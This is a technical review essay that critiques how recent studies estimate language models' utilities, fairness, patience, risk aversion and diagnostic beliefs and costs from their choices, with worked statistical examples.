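Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. These make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about repeatedly, so they began by fitting provisional utilities to choices from a random set of pairs. They then asked mostly about outcomes that looked close in utility and had appeared in few comparisons, refitting after each batch. Choices between outcomes with very different utilities, such as the kayak and the asteroid, would have added very little information. In most experiments they put each prompt to the model ten times at temperature 1 and averaged over the two orders of the options.

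The formula they used is a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and assumes that the model picks the outcome with the higher draw. The chance that it prefers $x$ to $y$ is then

$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

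$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. If two options' mean utilities are 1 apart and both variances are 1, the chance of choosing the option with the higher mean is $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2})$, or about 76%. If both variances are 4, the chance falls to 64% because the distributions overlap more. Softmax behaves similarly, giving 73% when two scores differ by 1.

Only differences between utilities matter here. Adding 5 to every mean leaves the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling every mean and standard deviation. An outcome with a utility of 2 is therefore not "twice as good" as one with a utility of 1.

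A fitted scale makes predictions that can be wrong. Suppose each option's utility has a variance of 1, and a model chooses X over Y 76% of the time and Y over Z 76% of the time. X's mean utility must then be about 2 higher than Z's, so the model should choose X over Z about 92% of the time. Other variances could lower that prediction, but never below 76%. If the model chooses X over Z only 60% of the time, the scale does not describe its choices, even though they contain no cycle.

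Mazeika and colleagues' main test would miss this failure because it checks the order of the outcomes but not the distances between their utilities. They counted how often the fitted utilities correctly predicted which outcome the model chose more often in pairs left out of the fit. If the utilities predicted that the model would choose an outcome 92% of the time and it chose that outcome 60% of the time, the test would count the prediction as correct.

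### How coherent the fitted utilities are

By these measures, the more capable models among the 23 in the study were also more coherent. Larger models had more definite preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. For the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples were cycles, compared with the 25% expected if every choice were a coin toss.

In the most demanding check, Mazeika and colleagues asked the models open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum they would save from a fire, and compared the answers with utilities fitted to forced choices. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 36.6% of the time. Agreement across question formats is better evidence of a stable preference than agreement on more A-or-B questions would be, but the models still often named something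 other than the top-ranked option.

They tested whether wording affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by translating the questions and outcomes into six other languages, introducing typing errors, replacing "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and placing the question after long stretches of software code. The utilities correlated strongly across all of these changes. However, none of the changes reframed an outcome, for example by describing a 10% fall in poverty as 90% of poor people remaining poor. The checks make it unlikely that the ranking depends on punctuation or labels, but they do not test for the kind of framing effect that Tversky and Kahneman found.

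How many choices could still flip depends on the correlation between the utilities under the two wordings. If those utilities follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.95, about 10% of all pairs have a different winner under the second wording, which is more than 12,000 pairs for 500 outcomes. At a correlation of 0.99, the share is still 4.5%.

The distances matter most for the study's best-known results, its exchange rates. For each kind of good, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

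$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

to the utilities of different quantities $N$, and worked out how much of one good has the same utility as a given amount of another. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

An exchange rate like this can come from a strong preference between countries or from a weak response to the number of lives. Suppose the curves for two countries have the same slope $a$, and all variances are 1. The exchange rate is $e^{g/a}$, where $g$ is the gap in utility between equal numbers of lives. If $a$ is 1, a rate of ten to one requires a gap of 2.3, and the model would favor one country about 95% of the time when the numbers are equal. If $a$ is 0.1, a gap of 0.23 gives the same rate, but the model would favor that country only 56% of the time. In the second case, the rate mostly reflects that the model hardly distinguishes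 between one life and ten. That would also make it less surprising that GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair of countries when Khan and colleagues allowed it to. A report of an exchange rate should therefore include the slope $a$ and how often the model chose each option at equal quantities.

### Improving an outcome step by step

*Incoherent Values?* (June 2026) tests whether a model's preferences extend to outcomes outside the original list. One such outcome might be an improved A, which has more of whatever makes A desirable. If a model prefers A to B and the improved A to A, it should also prefer the improved A to B, and picking B would be inconsistent.

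The experimenters took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. After an audit, 100 ladders remained. They had each model choose between every step and each of the same 30 unrelated statements, ten times in each order at temperature 0. This gave 3,000 curves per model, one for each pairing of ladder and statement, showing how often each step won. A curve passes if it never falls from one step to the next.

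The last column of the table converts the pass rate into how often a curve falls at a single step. Each curve has six steps where it can fall, and the calculation assumes that falls are independent of each other.

| Model | Reasoning | Curves that never fall | Implied share of steps that fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Off | 25.3% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | On | 58.2% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Off | 54.1% | 10% |
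| GPT-5.4 Mini | On | 74.3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | Off | 41.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | On | 58.6% | 9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 80.1%, and the average over 16 configurations was 59.5%. Larger models did not consistently do better. Mini outscored the larger Standard model, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, matched Standard with reasoning. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

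*Incoherent Values?* presents these results as evidence against the claim that coherence grows with scale, but the two studies measure different things. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 are usually far apart in value, so a model can rank them correctly with only a coarse sense of what is better. Neighboring steps on a ladder are close in value by design. A larger model could therefore have a more orderly ranking overall and still be unreliable about small improvements.

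Because a single dip makes a whole curve fail, the study adds two more lenient measures. The first fits the closest steadily rising or steadily falling curve to each observed curve and calculates how much of the variation it captures, which averaged 93%. A curve that falls all the way therefore also scores high. The second, the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, checks whether higher steps tend to win more often, and it found a statistically significant tendency in 77.2% of curves. That share is probably too high, because the test treats all 20 answers as independent, and at temperature 0 repeated answers to the same prompt are mostly copies.

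A third check asks whether a step's position on the ladder helps to predict choices left out of the fit. For step $t$ and comparison statement $c$, the formula is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{ladder statement})}{P(\text{comparison statement})} = \alpha + \beta(t-4) + \gamma_c$$

where $\beta$ is the effect of moving up one step and $\gamma_c$ allows for some comparison statements being harder to beat. The experimenters fitted the formula to 80% of the combinations of step and statement and predicted the rest. They then took one answer in which the model chose the ladder statement and one in which it did not, and asked how often the formula gave the first a higher probability. It did so 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% after they shuffled the step numbers. The models clearly respond to the improvements, then, even when they do not respond in perfect order.

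This is still a weak test of prediction, because the fit used other steps of the same ladder in the same template. A direct test of stable preferences would fit utilities to choices under one wording, use them to predict choices under an equivalent wording, and compare the accuracy with that of predictions under the first wording. The difference would measure how much the fitted scale depends on the wording.

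### What could break a curve

Random noise could produce many failures. Suppose a Thurstonian agent values one step as much as the comparison statement and the next step 0.2 more, with variances of 1. It will choose the first step over the statement 50% of the time and the second 56% of the time. If each comparison is asked 20 times, there is about a 30% chance that the agent will choose the worse step more often than the better one. At temperature 1, an agent that fits Mazeika and colleagues' formula perfectly could therefore fail on most of its curves.

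Temperature 0 removes most of this noise. If a model has a fixed utility for each outcome and a fixed bias toward one position, its curve should rise in steps from 0% to perhaps 50%, where the two orders give different answers, and then to 100%. Some noise remains because commercial services do not always return identical answers even at temperature 0, and one changed answer in 20 can make a curve dip. However, *Incoherent Values?* reports that win rates were mostly near 0% or 100%, which suggests that tiny dips are not the main cause. The study also describes a resampling check and a count of statistically significant falls. Either would help settle this, but it gives no results for them.

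Flat curves cause the opposite problem, since a model passes if it never chooses any version of the ladder statement. Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed on 80.1% of curves, but only 58.0% of its curves showed a significant upward trend, so at least 22% passed without one. Many of these may be sensible, as no improvement to a kayak should make it preferable to a cure for cancer. But they don't show that the model responded to the improvements, and they make it hard to compare models. A fairer score would exclude flat curves.

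The ladders are another possible source of error. For example, a step meant to improve a salary might also have moved the job to another city, in which case a model could reasonably like it less. GPT-5.5 audited each step for unintended changes like this. Of the original 146 ladders, 9 passed this part of the audit, 22 failed, and 115 were inconclusive. The study kept the inconclusive ones if they passed its other checks.

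The models' own judgments limit how much this can explain. When they compared two steps of the same ladder directly, their choices matched the intended order 97.3% of the time on average, and those of GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning matched it 99.4% of the time. Even if all of Standard's mismatches involved neighboring steps, they would affect only 2% of neighboring pairs, while its curves fell on 9% of steps. Disputed steps could therefore account for at most about a quarter of its failures. For Mini with reasoning, the same estimate is 3% against 5%, so the ladders could account for more than half of its failures. These limits are rough because a flaw in a step may matter in one comparison and not in another.

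The gap between direct and indirect comparisons may also arise because an improvement is easier to see when two steps are side by side and differ in a few words. When each step appears separately against an unrelated statement, the model has to judge its value afresh. In Caplin and Martin's marble lotteries, people similarly chose the worse lottery when the layout hid the comparison. A broken curve may therefore reflect how a model reads each version rather than a change in what it values.

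The study also suggests that models are least coherent where human writers disagree. When models answered without reasoning, 40% of curves about religion passed, compared with 68% of those about life and species. But only one of the 100 ladders concerns religion and four concern life and species, so the difference could easily come from the particular ladders rather than the topics.

### Fairness when the game is in disguise

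A list of fitted utilities gives no prediction for outcomes not on it. Economists avoid this problem by assuming that utility follows a formula with a few parameters, such as how much an agent dislikes inequality. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) estimated such parameters for open models released in 2024 and 2025.

They used a dictator game, in which player A divides a pot of money and offers a share $p$ to player B. If B rejects the offer, A keeps everything. A selfish player A should therefore offer nothing. To measure departures from selfishness, they used a utility function that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt introduced in 1999:

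$$v(p) = (1-p) - \alpha \max(1-2p,\,0) - \beta \max(2p-1,\,0)$$

The first term is A's own share. The weight on inequality in A's favor is $\alpha$, and the weight on inequality in B's favor is $\beta$. Other papers often swap the two letters. The softmax rule converts these utilities into choice probabilities to account for random noise in the choices.

Converted from logarithms, the estimates of $\alpha$ were 3.7 for OLMo 2, 2.3 for Mistral Small 3.2 and 1.5 for Phi 4. Cook and colleagues compare the models' estimates with 0.42 from a review of human experiments, and conclude that most of the models dislike inequality more than people do. Llama 4 Maverick was the exception, with an estimate of 0.17.

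The formula makes the size of $\alpha$ hard to interpret. Below an even split, raising the offer by one percentage point takes one point from A and reduces the inequality by two, for a net gain of $2\alpha - 1$. The best offer is therefore half the pot if $\alpha$ is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. Values of 0.6 and 6 imply the same best offer and differ only in how rarely the agent strays from it. An offer of 30% is a best choice only if $\alpha$ is exactly 0.5, so the formula treats it as noise. The game also provides little evidence about $\beta$, because even a completely selfish player would not give away more than half.

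Cook and colleagues then disguised the game as other situations with the same payoff structure. In one version, a traveler with leftover yen can sell them to a friend at a discount of $p$ or exchange them at the full rate. In another, a landlord can offer a tenant a lower rent. They did not estimate $\alpha$ again for these versions, but the table shows how the offers changed. The figures come from regressions that control for the size of the pot, and cover only prompts that did not ask for a rationale. The dictator column is for the version in which the model advises player A.

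| Model | Dictator game | Currency exchange | Landlord versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 39% | 6–22% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 53% | 6–16% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 16% | 23% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 13% | 26–28% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 12–13% |

Most offers fell in the disguised game. In a version about a currency trader and an institutional buyer, the offers of both Llama 4 models fell to zero. Offers that low would imply an $\alpha$ below 0.5, so for several models the estimate from the undisguised game would give the wrong prediction for the disguised one. Gemma 3's offers rose in the landlord versions, so the disguise does not make every model more selfish.

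These shifts show an unstable preference only if the versions are equivalent. They involve the same money but different recipients, and somebody who cares about fairness might share with a stranger and still charge a bank the full price. One of the landlord versions also has a tenant ask how large a reduction to expect, which calls for a prediction rather than a choice. However, if the models were weighing who benefits, they should have been more generous to a best friend than to an acquaintance. In the currency version, whether the recipient was a best friend or an acquaintance made no significant difference for any of the five models.

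Misunderstanding the game may explain more. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40–50%. That would matter in the ultimatum game, where a rejection leaves both players with nothing, but here a rejection would have given player A the whole pot. Cook and colleagues report that models often referred to the research literature on such games, and that the disguises seemed to work partly by leading them away from it. The adviser prompt also states that player A wants as many points as possible, yet OLMo 2 and Phi 4 recommended giving away about half. A taste for fairness can't justify that advice to someone with that goal.

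The stated goal also makes it harder to compare roles. Mistral Small 3.2 recommended an offer of about 6% when it advised player A, but offered about 51% when told to be player A. Cook and colleagues attribute the difference to perspective, but the prompts that assign the model that role leave out the reminder about points. The model may have recommended the low offer to follow the stated goal, and defaulted to an even split without one.

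### Patience in a job search

Cook and colleagues also estimated models' patience, using a job-search problem. An unemployed worker receives a fixed benefit and one wage offer each day, and must either accept the offer permanently or wait for another. The lowest wage a model accepts implies its discount factor, the value it places on a dollar tomorrow relative to a dollar today. A second wording describes the same problem as selling a financial asset that pays a dividend.

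| Model | Discount factor, asset wording | Discount factor, job wording |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Phi 4 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

These are regression estimates for typical wages and benefits. Changing the wording made two of the models look much more patient and the other two much less so. A discount factor estimated under one wording would therefore be a poor predictor of the lowest offer a model accepts under the other.

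The experiment may not have measured patience, because the job prompt includes an instruction to maximize lifetime income. A worker who follows that instruction values a dollar tomorrow as much as a dollar today, apart from the chance of dying before receiving it. A discount factor of 0.2 therefore more likely reflects poor calculation, or a failure to follow the instruction, than a preference for money now. The models' response to the risk of dying supports this reading. A higher risk should make a worker accept a lower wage, but it hardly affected the lowest wage that most of the models accepted. The only statistically significant response was from OLMo 2, whose lowest accepted wage rose with the risk.

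### What a model would pay to avoid risk

Buchanan and Foster estimated risk aversion by having 12 models choose between investments. In their formula, an investment with expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both in percent, has the utility

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

so a higher $\beta$ means a stronger dislike of risk. Every model had a positive $\beta$, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B.

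We can convert these numbers into a willingness to pay, the most that an agent would give up to get something. For an investment with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, the formula implies that Qwen would give up about 1.6 percentage points of expected return to bring the standard deviation down to 20%, and Ministral would give up about 6.7. A client could therefore get a very different portfolio depending on which model chose it.

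Buchanan and Foster also tested their method on models whose preferences they knew. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to choose as if $\beta$ were 0.0001 and another as if it were 0.0045, then estimated $\beta$ for each from menus that were not used in training. The estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. The method can therefore recover a model's utility function when that function has the assumed form.

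The estimates are less reliable when the set of options changes. In the consistency tests, adding a clearly worse third investment shifted the odds between the first two far more for Gemma 4 than for Llama 3.1 8B. This may not mean that Gemma is much less stable, because the index used in those tests depends on how strongly a model responds to any difference in utility. One extra percentage point of expected return moves Gemma's scores about 38 times as far as Llama's.

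Dividing by that sensitivity converts the indices to units of return. Gemma's index, a 15-fold change in the odds, is equivalent to about 1.8 percentage points of return, while Llama's, a change of only 17% in the odds, is equivalent to about 4 points. The conversion is approximate because the indices are averages, but it suggests that the model with the more stable odds may have the less stable willingness to pay. Someone who wants to use these estimates as prices should therefore check their stability in units of return.

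The estimates also come from a single kind of decision, and Buchanan and Foster caution that the same preferences may not apply to other kinds. Even within gambles, the willingness to pay inferred from a model's choices can differ from the price it states. The four models in the forum post on gambles often chose one gamble but gave a higher price for the other.

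## Telling beliefs apart from preferences

Buchanan and Foster's formula takes the return and risk of each investment as given. A model deciding whether a patient is ill usually has to estimate the probability itself. Its decision then depends on both that estimate and how much it weighs each possible error, and we can't separate the two from its decisions alone. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, found that estimates of belief and utility stayed vague in simulations with realistic numbers of choices, because a change in one could be offset by a change in the other. Gambles with stated probabilities should reveal the utilities in principle, but including them narrowed the uncertainty about utility by less than 1% with the number of choices held fixed.

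Manski's remedy was to ask people how likely they think the outcomes are. Yamin and colleagues apply it to language models in two papers. One, from February 2026, tests whether a model's reported probability could be the belief behind its decisions. The other, from May, treats the reported probabilities as beliefs and estimates the costs that best explain the decisions. The test has to come first, because an error in the beliefs would cause an error in the estimated costs.

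### A probability and a decision

Both papers use the same four medical questions: whether a patient has structural heart disease, whether a patient has diabetes or prediabetes, whether a child has a fever, and whether a crying infant has colic. The data for the first two come from hospital records and a national health survey, and clinicians specified the probabilities for the other two. The models are GPT-5 at its high and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. OpenAI and DeepSeek have since released stronger models.

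Each prompt describes a patient in a sentence or two, such as a man aged 50 to 69 with a particular abnormality on his heart tracing. One version asks for the probability that he has the condition. Another asks whether the model can decide if he is likely to have it, and what it would decide if it had to. The second version uses a fresh context to keep the model from fitting its decision to a number it has just written. The model can diagnose the patient as ill, diagnose him as healthy, or defer by saying that it can't decide. In the February paper, each model answered five times for each of 200 patients per task.

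### Could the reported probability be the belief?

Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness for each of 200 patients, and diagnoses 80 of them as ill.

| | Patients | Actually ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed as ill | 80 | 36 | 45% |
| Not diagnosed as ill | 120 | 24 | 20% |
| All patients given 30% | 200 | 60 | 30% |

The reports are accurate on average, since 30% of the 200 patients are ill. But the patients the model diagnosed were more than twice as likely to be ill as the rest, a difference far too large to be chance. If the model had believed that every patient had the same 30% risk, and had based its decisions on that belief, the two groups would have been ill at about the same rate. Its decisions must therefore have used information that its reports left out.

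The first condition is therefore that once we know the reported probability, we should learn nothing more about the truth from the decision. Wilder, one of the co-authors, explains in *do llms have beliefs* that this is because a belief should summarize everything an agent knows about the unknown.

The test requires no assumption about how the agent weighs missed diagnoses against false ones. An agent that decides by its beliefs treats all patients it believes have a 30% risk alike. Depending on that weighting, it may diagnose all of them, none of them or, if its choices are noisy, a random share such as 40%. In each case, its diagnoses don't separate the ill from the healthy within this group. The same holds for an agent that exaggerates small probabilities or dislikes losses more than it likes gains, because it also treats patients alike when it believes their risk is equal.

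If a model's beliefs don't match the stated risk, it can be hard to estimate how bad the model considers each kind of error. Taken at face value, a stated risk of 30% at which the model is nearly undecided implies that it counts a missed illness as about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. But if the model was separating patients it considered 45% likely to be ill from patients it considered 20% likely, any ratio between 1.2 and 4 would explain its decisions.

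The second condition is that as the reported probability of illness rises, the odds of diagnosing a patient as ill rather than healthy should never fall. The odds of diagnosing illness rather than deferring, and of deferring rather than diagnosing health, should not fall either. If a model diagnoses 40% of patients as ill at a reported risk of 30%, but 25% at a reported risk of 50%, it either isn't acting on those reports or is responding to them in the wrong direction.

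### How the models did

To check the first condition, the February paper trained a statistical model to predict each decision from the reported probability, then added whether the patient was actually ill as a second input. If the reported probability captures the belief behind the decision, the second input should not improve the predictions. The table shows the percentage by which it reduced the prediction error, measured by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

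| Model | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 High | 4.2 | 11.5 | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5 Minimal | 16.4 | 14.8 | 12.7 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 22.8 | −2.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.0 | 0.6 | 8.4 | 12.3 |

GPT-5 High had the lowest average, at about 5%, and GPT-5 Minimal the highest, at about 12%. The reported probability was close to a complete summary for several combinations of model and task, but clearly not for others. A more direct estimate of the leftover information was above zero in all 16 combinations. But the two measures sometimes differ on the size of the problem. The direct estimate was largest for Llama on colic, even though knowing the truth improved the predictions there by less than 1%.

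Noise in the reported probabilities probably explains part of why a model's decisions reveal information about the patient that its reports miss. When a model answered the same probability question five times, its answers had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If its decisions follow a steadier underlying belief, they will be less affected by this noise than a single report. Poor calibration isn't the explanation, because correcting the reports to match the actual frequencies of illness did not remove the additional information in the decisions.

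Preferences can also cause a failure. Suppose a model gives an older and a younger patient the same 30% chance of being ill but considers a missed illness worse in the older one, so it diagnoses more of the older patients. If it also underestimates how often older patients are ill, the patients it diagnoses will be ill more often than the rest, even though its reports were honest. The February paper allows for this by also giving the statistical model the full description of the patient. The improvement from adding the patient's true condition usually shrank but remained statistically significant in 12 of 16 cases. The paper counts the remaining improvement as inconsistency between belief and decision.

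That last step is doubtful. The language model never saw whether the patient was ill, so its decision could depend on the illness only through the description. If a statistical model made full use of the description, adding whether the patient was ill would not improve it, however inconsistent the language model was. The remaining improvement therefore shows that the statistical model did not make full use of the description.

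The second condition held more often. GPT-5 High had no significant violations on any task. In choices between diagnosing illness and diagnosing health, only Llama violated the condition, in half of its comparisons on diabetes. Most other violations involved deferral. For example, DeepSeek violated the condition in 30% of comparisons between deferring and diagnosing health, on both heart disease and fever.

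Probabilities that guide decisions well can still be inconsistent with each other. If 40% of patients smoke, and the model puts the risk at 50% for smokers and 20% for everyone else, it should put the risk at 32%, the weighted average, for a patient who may or may not smoke. The language models usually departed further from this rule than a simple statistical model did, and the ones whose reported probabilities best fitted their decisions did not reliably follow it more closely.

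A model could pass both conditions even if the probabilities it reports differ from its beliefs. It might, for example, always report half the odds it acts on, writing 30% when it behaves as if the risk were 46%. It would pass because its reports would still rank the patients correctly and leave nothing out. But anyone who used those reports to infer how it weighs errors would conclude that it gives a missed illness twice as much weight as it does. The tests can show that a report leaves out information or that decisions conflict with it, but not whether all the reports are distorted in the same way.

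### Estimating the costs

The May paper assumes that a false alarm has a loss of $c_{FP}$, a missed illness a loss of $c_{FN}$, and deferring a loss of $c_D$ whether or not the patient is ill. A correct diagnosis has zero loss. The table shows the expected losses for a model with $c_{FP} = 1$, $c_{FN} = 3$ and $c_D = 0.5$.

| Option | Expected loss | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
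| Diagnose as ill | $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Diagnose as healthy | $p\,c_{FN}$ | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Defer | $c_D$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This model should diagnose health when the probability of illness is below 1 in 6, defer between 1 in 6 and 1 in 2, and diagnose illness above that. An experimenter who knows the probabilities can infer the model's preferences from the points where it switches. If it switches from deferring to diagnosing illness at 1 in 2, it treats deferring as half as bad as a false alarm. If it switches from diagnosing health to deferring at 1 in 6, it treats a missed illness as six times as bad as deferring.

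Real choices are too noisy to have sharp switching points, so the paper uses a logit rule, which has the same form as softmax. With $L_a(p)$ for the expected loss of option $a$, the probability of choosing it is

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(-L_a(p)/\beta)}{\sum_{b} \exp(-L_b(p)/\beta)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the amount of noise. At $p = 0.3$ and $\beta = 1$, the model in the example defers 40% of the time, diagnoses illness 33% of the time and diagnoses health 27% of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the costs that make the observed decisions most probable.

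Multiplying all three costs and $\beta$ by ten gives the same choice probabilities, so the data can show only how large the costs are relative to one another, not their absolute sizes. Yamin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 and report the costs of a missed illness and of deferral, each as a ratio to the cost of a false alarm.

The logit rule is an approximation here. Buchanan and Foster showed that it is exact for a language model that states its choice in a single token, but they left open whether the preferences measured this way survive deliberation. In the medical tasks, GPT-5 High reasons at length before writing a two-line answer. Its choice depends on the reasoning it happened to produce, so its choice probabilities need not follow the logit rule.

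### Estimated and self-reported costs

To check the estimates, Yamin and colleagues counted how often a model's decision was the best one given its reported probability and a set of costs. They also asked each model to state the costs itself. The table shows the percentage of decisions that matched the best one. In the last three columns, the decision prompt contained an extra piece of information. The first two of these columns use newly estimated costs, and the last uses costs fitted to decisions made under a specified cost function.

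| Model | Self-reported costs | Estimated costs | True probability in prompt | Own probability in prompt | Cost function in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 High | 58.0 | 74.6 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5 Minimal | 24.2 | 82.2 | 89.8 | 86.9 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 | 98.8 | 94.5 | 73.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 | 90.6 | 85.0 | 76.7 |

For every model, the estimated costs describe the decisions better than the self-reported costs do. Most models' self-reported costs gave a missed illness considerably more weight, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. Showing the model a particular patient before asking for the costs did not reliably help. The match was 57.9% for GPT-5 High and 32.4% for DeepSeek.

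Yamin and colleagues conclude that models are poor at describing their own objectives. Their comparison of self-reported and estimated costs is somewhat unfair to the self-reports, because they chose the estimated costs to fit the decisions used in the comparison. They also ask different questions in the two prompts. For the self-reports, they ask what the relative costs "should be" in a clinical decision support system and describe deferral as sending the patient for further tests. For the decisions, they ask only whether the patient is likely to have the condition, and mention no system, tests or consequences. A model could give sensible answers about how a clinic should weigh its errors and about what is likely, without the two matching.

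A model can get a high percentage in the second column without having coherent goals. In some tasks the models deferred almost every time, so the estimated cost of deferral was close to zero. A model that always defers matches that cost perfectly, just as a buyer who always splits the budget evenly satisfies GARP. GPT-5 Minimal's decisions about diabetes matched its estimated costs 98.6% of the time and its self-reported costs 0% of the time. This would fit a model that nearly always deferred but reported a substantial cost of deferral when asked. Each score should be compared with the score of the best constant answer.

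### A stated probability changes the costs too

If beliefs and costs are separate parts of a model's decision-making, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Yamin and colleagues tested this by telling the model the true probability, which should correct only its belief, and by specifying a cost function, which should change only its costs.

They measured a prompt's benefit by how much it reduced the total cost of the model's errors. For example, if the total falls from 200 to 150 under some chosen cost function, the gain is 25%. They then simulated a perfectly rational agent with the model's estimated costs and reported beliefs, changed only the part that the prompt was meant to change, and compared the simulated gain with the actual one. In a second simulation, they used the costs estimated from the model's decisions after the new prompt. The table shows the correlations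 between simulated and actual gains.

| Added to the prompt | Only the intended part changes | Costs re-estimated after the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | −0.26 | 0.75 |
| Cost function | 0.56 | 0.91 |

When the prompt specified a cost function, the simple prediction was fairly good but not perfect, because models only partly adopted the specified costs. The estimated ratios moved away from the specified ones in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 High and 25% for GPT-5 Minimal, and most often for DeepSeek.

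When the prompt stated a probability, the cases with the largest predicted gains from a better belief tended to gain slightly less than the others. The simple prediction failed because the estimated costs changed along with the belief, mainly through a higher estimated cost of deferral.

This can make a forecast wrong. For example, suppose the model with costs of 1, 3 and 0.5 believes a patient has a 30% chance of being ill when the true chance is 40%. It defers at either probability, so the forecast is that telling it the true chance will not change its choice. But if the prompt that tells it this also doubles its cost of deferral to 1, it will diagnose the patient as ill, with an expected loss of 0.6.

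The two correlations in the last column, 0.75 and 0.91, are weaker evidence than they look because the costs were re-estimated from the same decisions they are supposed to explain. The correlations therefore show how well the cost model can describe the new decisions after the fact. The 0.91 also doesn't prove that beliefs stayed the same when the prompt specified costs, because a uniform change in the odds of illness could show up as a change in the re-estimated costs.

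Direct evidence on that point comes from asking for the probability with a cost function in the prompt. GPT-5 High's reported probabilities then differed from its standard ones by a root mean square of 0.11, barely more than the 0.09 between repetitions of the standard question. The difference was 0.16 for DeepSeek and 0.22 for Llama, against 0.09 and 0.10 between repetitions. So costs can change while GPT-5 High's beliefs stay nearly fixed, but mentioning costs to Llama also changes its beliefs.

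### Why the costs might have moved

In the most informative condition, the prompt included the model's own probability estimate. The model had already produced that number from the same description, so an agent that was using it all along should not have changed its decisions. Yet the estimated costs changed substantially, and the decisions became more definite. This is close to a framing effect in the strict sense, because the two prompts describe the same patient and differ only in whether they state a number the model could supply itself.

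The model may not have used its probability in the first decision, in which case its preferences could have stayed the same throughout. A model that never works out a probability can't compare it with a threshold, and deferring is a natural response to a vague impression. On this view, the first prompt left the model less well informed in Caplin and Martin's sense. The rise in GPT-5 High's consistency from 74.6% to 100% fits this account.

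The result also fits a less flattering explanation. The decision prompt asks whether the patient is "likely" to have the condition, so once the prompt states a probability, a model can answer by checking whether the number is above 50%, without weighing any costs. Such a model would score 100%, with equal costs for both errors and a high cost for deferring. It would be reading the word "likely" correctly, but its answers would not show how it would trade missed illnesses against false alarms if it were treating patients.

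The cost model also assigns deferral a single fixed cost, but the value of deferring a diagnosis depends on how much more there is to learn. Describing the probability in the prompt as one that "has been estimated" may lead the language model to assume that somebody has already done the analysis and that waiting is less useful. It would then defer less because it expects less from further tests, but the fitting procedure would record this as a higher cost of deferral.

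The prompts printed in the paper also differ in the example of the required format that ends each one. The example begins "Can decide: No" in the baseline prompt and "Can decide: Yes" in the prompts with a probability or a cost function. If the experiments used these exact texts, some of the drop in deferral may come from models imitating the example. A formatting instruction alone had a large effect on Tagliabue and Dung's wellbeing questionnaire. Rerunning the baseline with the other example would show how much the example matters.

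Whichever explanation is right, costs estimated under one prompt did not carry over to a prompt that added a probability, so they are not a reliable way to predict decisions there. It is less certain whether the assumption of a fixed utility is wrong. Rejecting it would require showing that no single set of costs fits both prompts, even after allowing for what the model took in. The obvious next experiment would ask about an action, such as starting treatment, instead of "is the patient likely to have it?", and would keep the example, the question and the stated probability the same in every wording. If the model accepts that probability, its belief about the illness can't explain any remaining difference between wordings.

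If the prompt includes the probability, the result describes only how the model trades off errors when it has an explicit number. Many users will never provide one, and the model may behave differently for them. The same limitation applied when Zhang and colleagues stated both the chance of success and the chance of failure.

### What the robustness checks cover

Yamin and colleagues checked in several ways whether errors in the reported probabilities could have distorted their cost estimates. When they added random noise that shifted the reports by about 10% on average, the estimated cost ratios for the baseline prompt typically moved by no more than 2.5%. Replacing each report with the average of five changed the ratios by less than 2%. The averaging check is more convincing, because the models' reports vary between repetitions by about twice as much as the added noise.

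Another check used the probabilities that models gave when the prompt contained a cost function. The ratio of the weight given to a missed illness to that given to a false alarm typically changed by 0.12 to 0.14 for GPT-5 and by 0.59 for Llama. These probabilities predicted decisions less well for three of the four models, which is why the paper relies on the standard question. When using the method, it is therefore better to ask for the probability without mentioning what is at stake.

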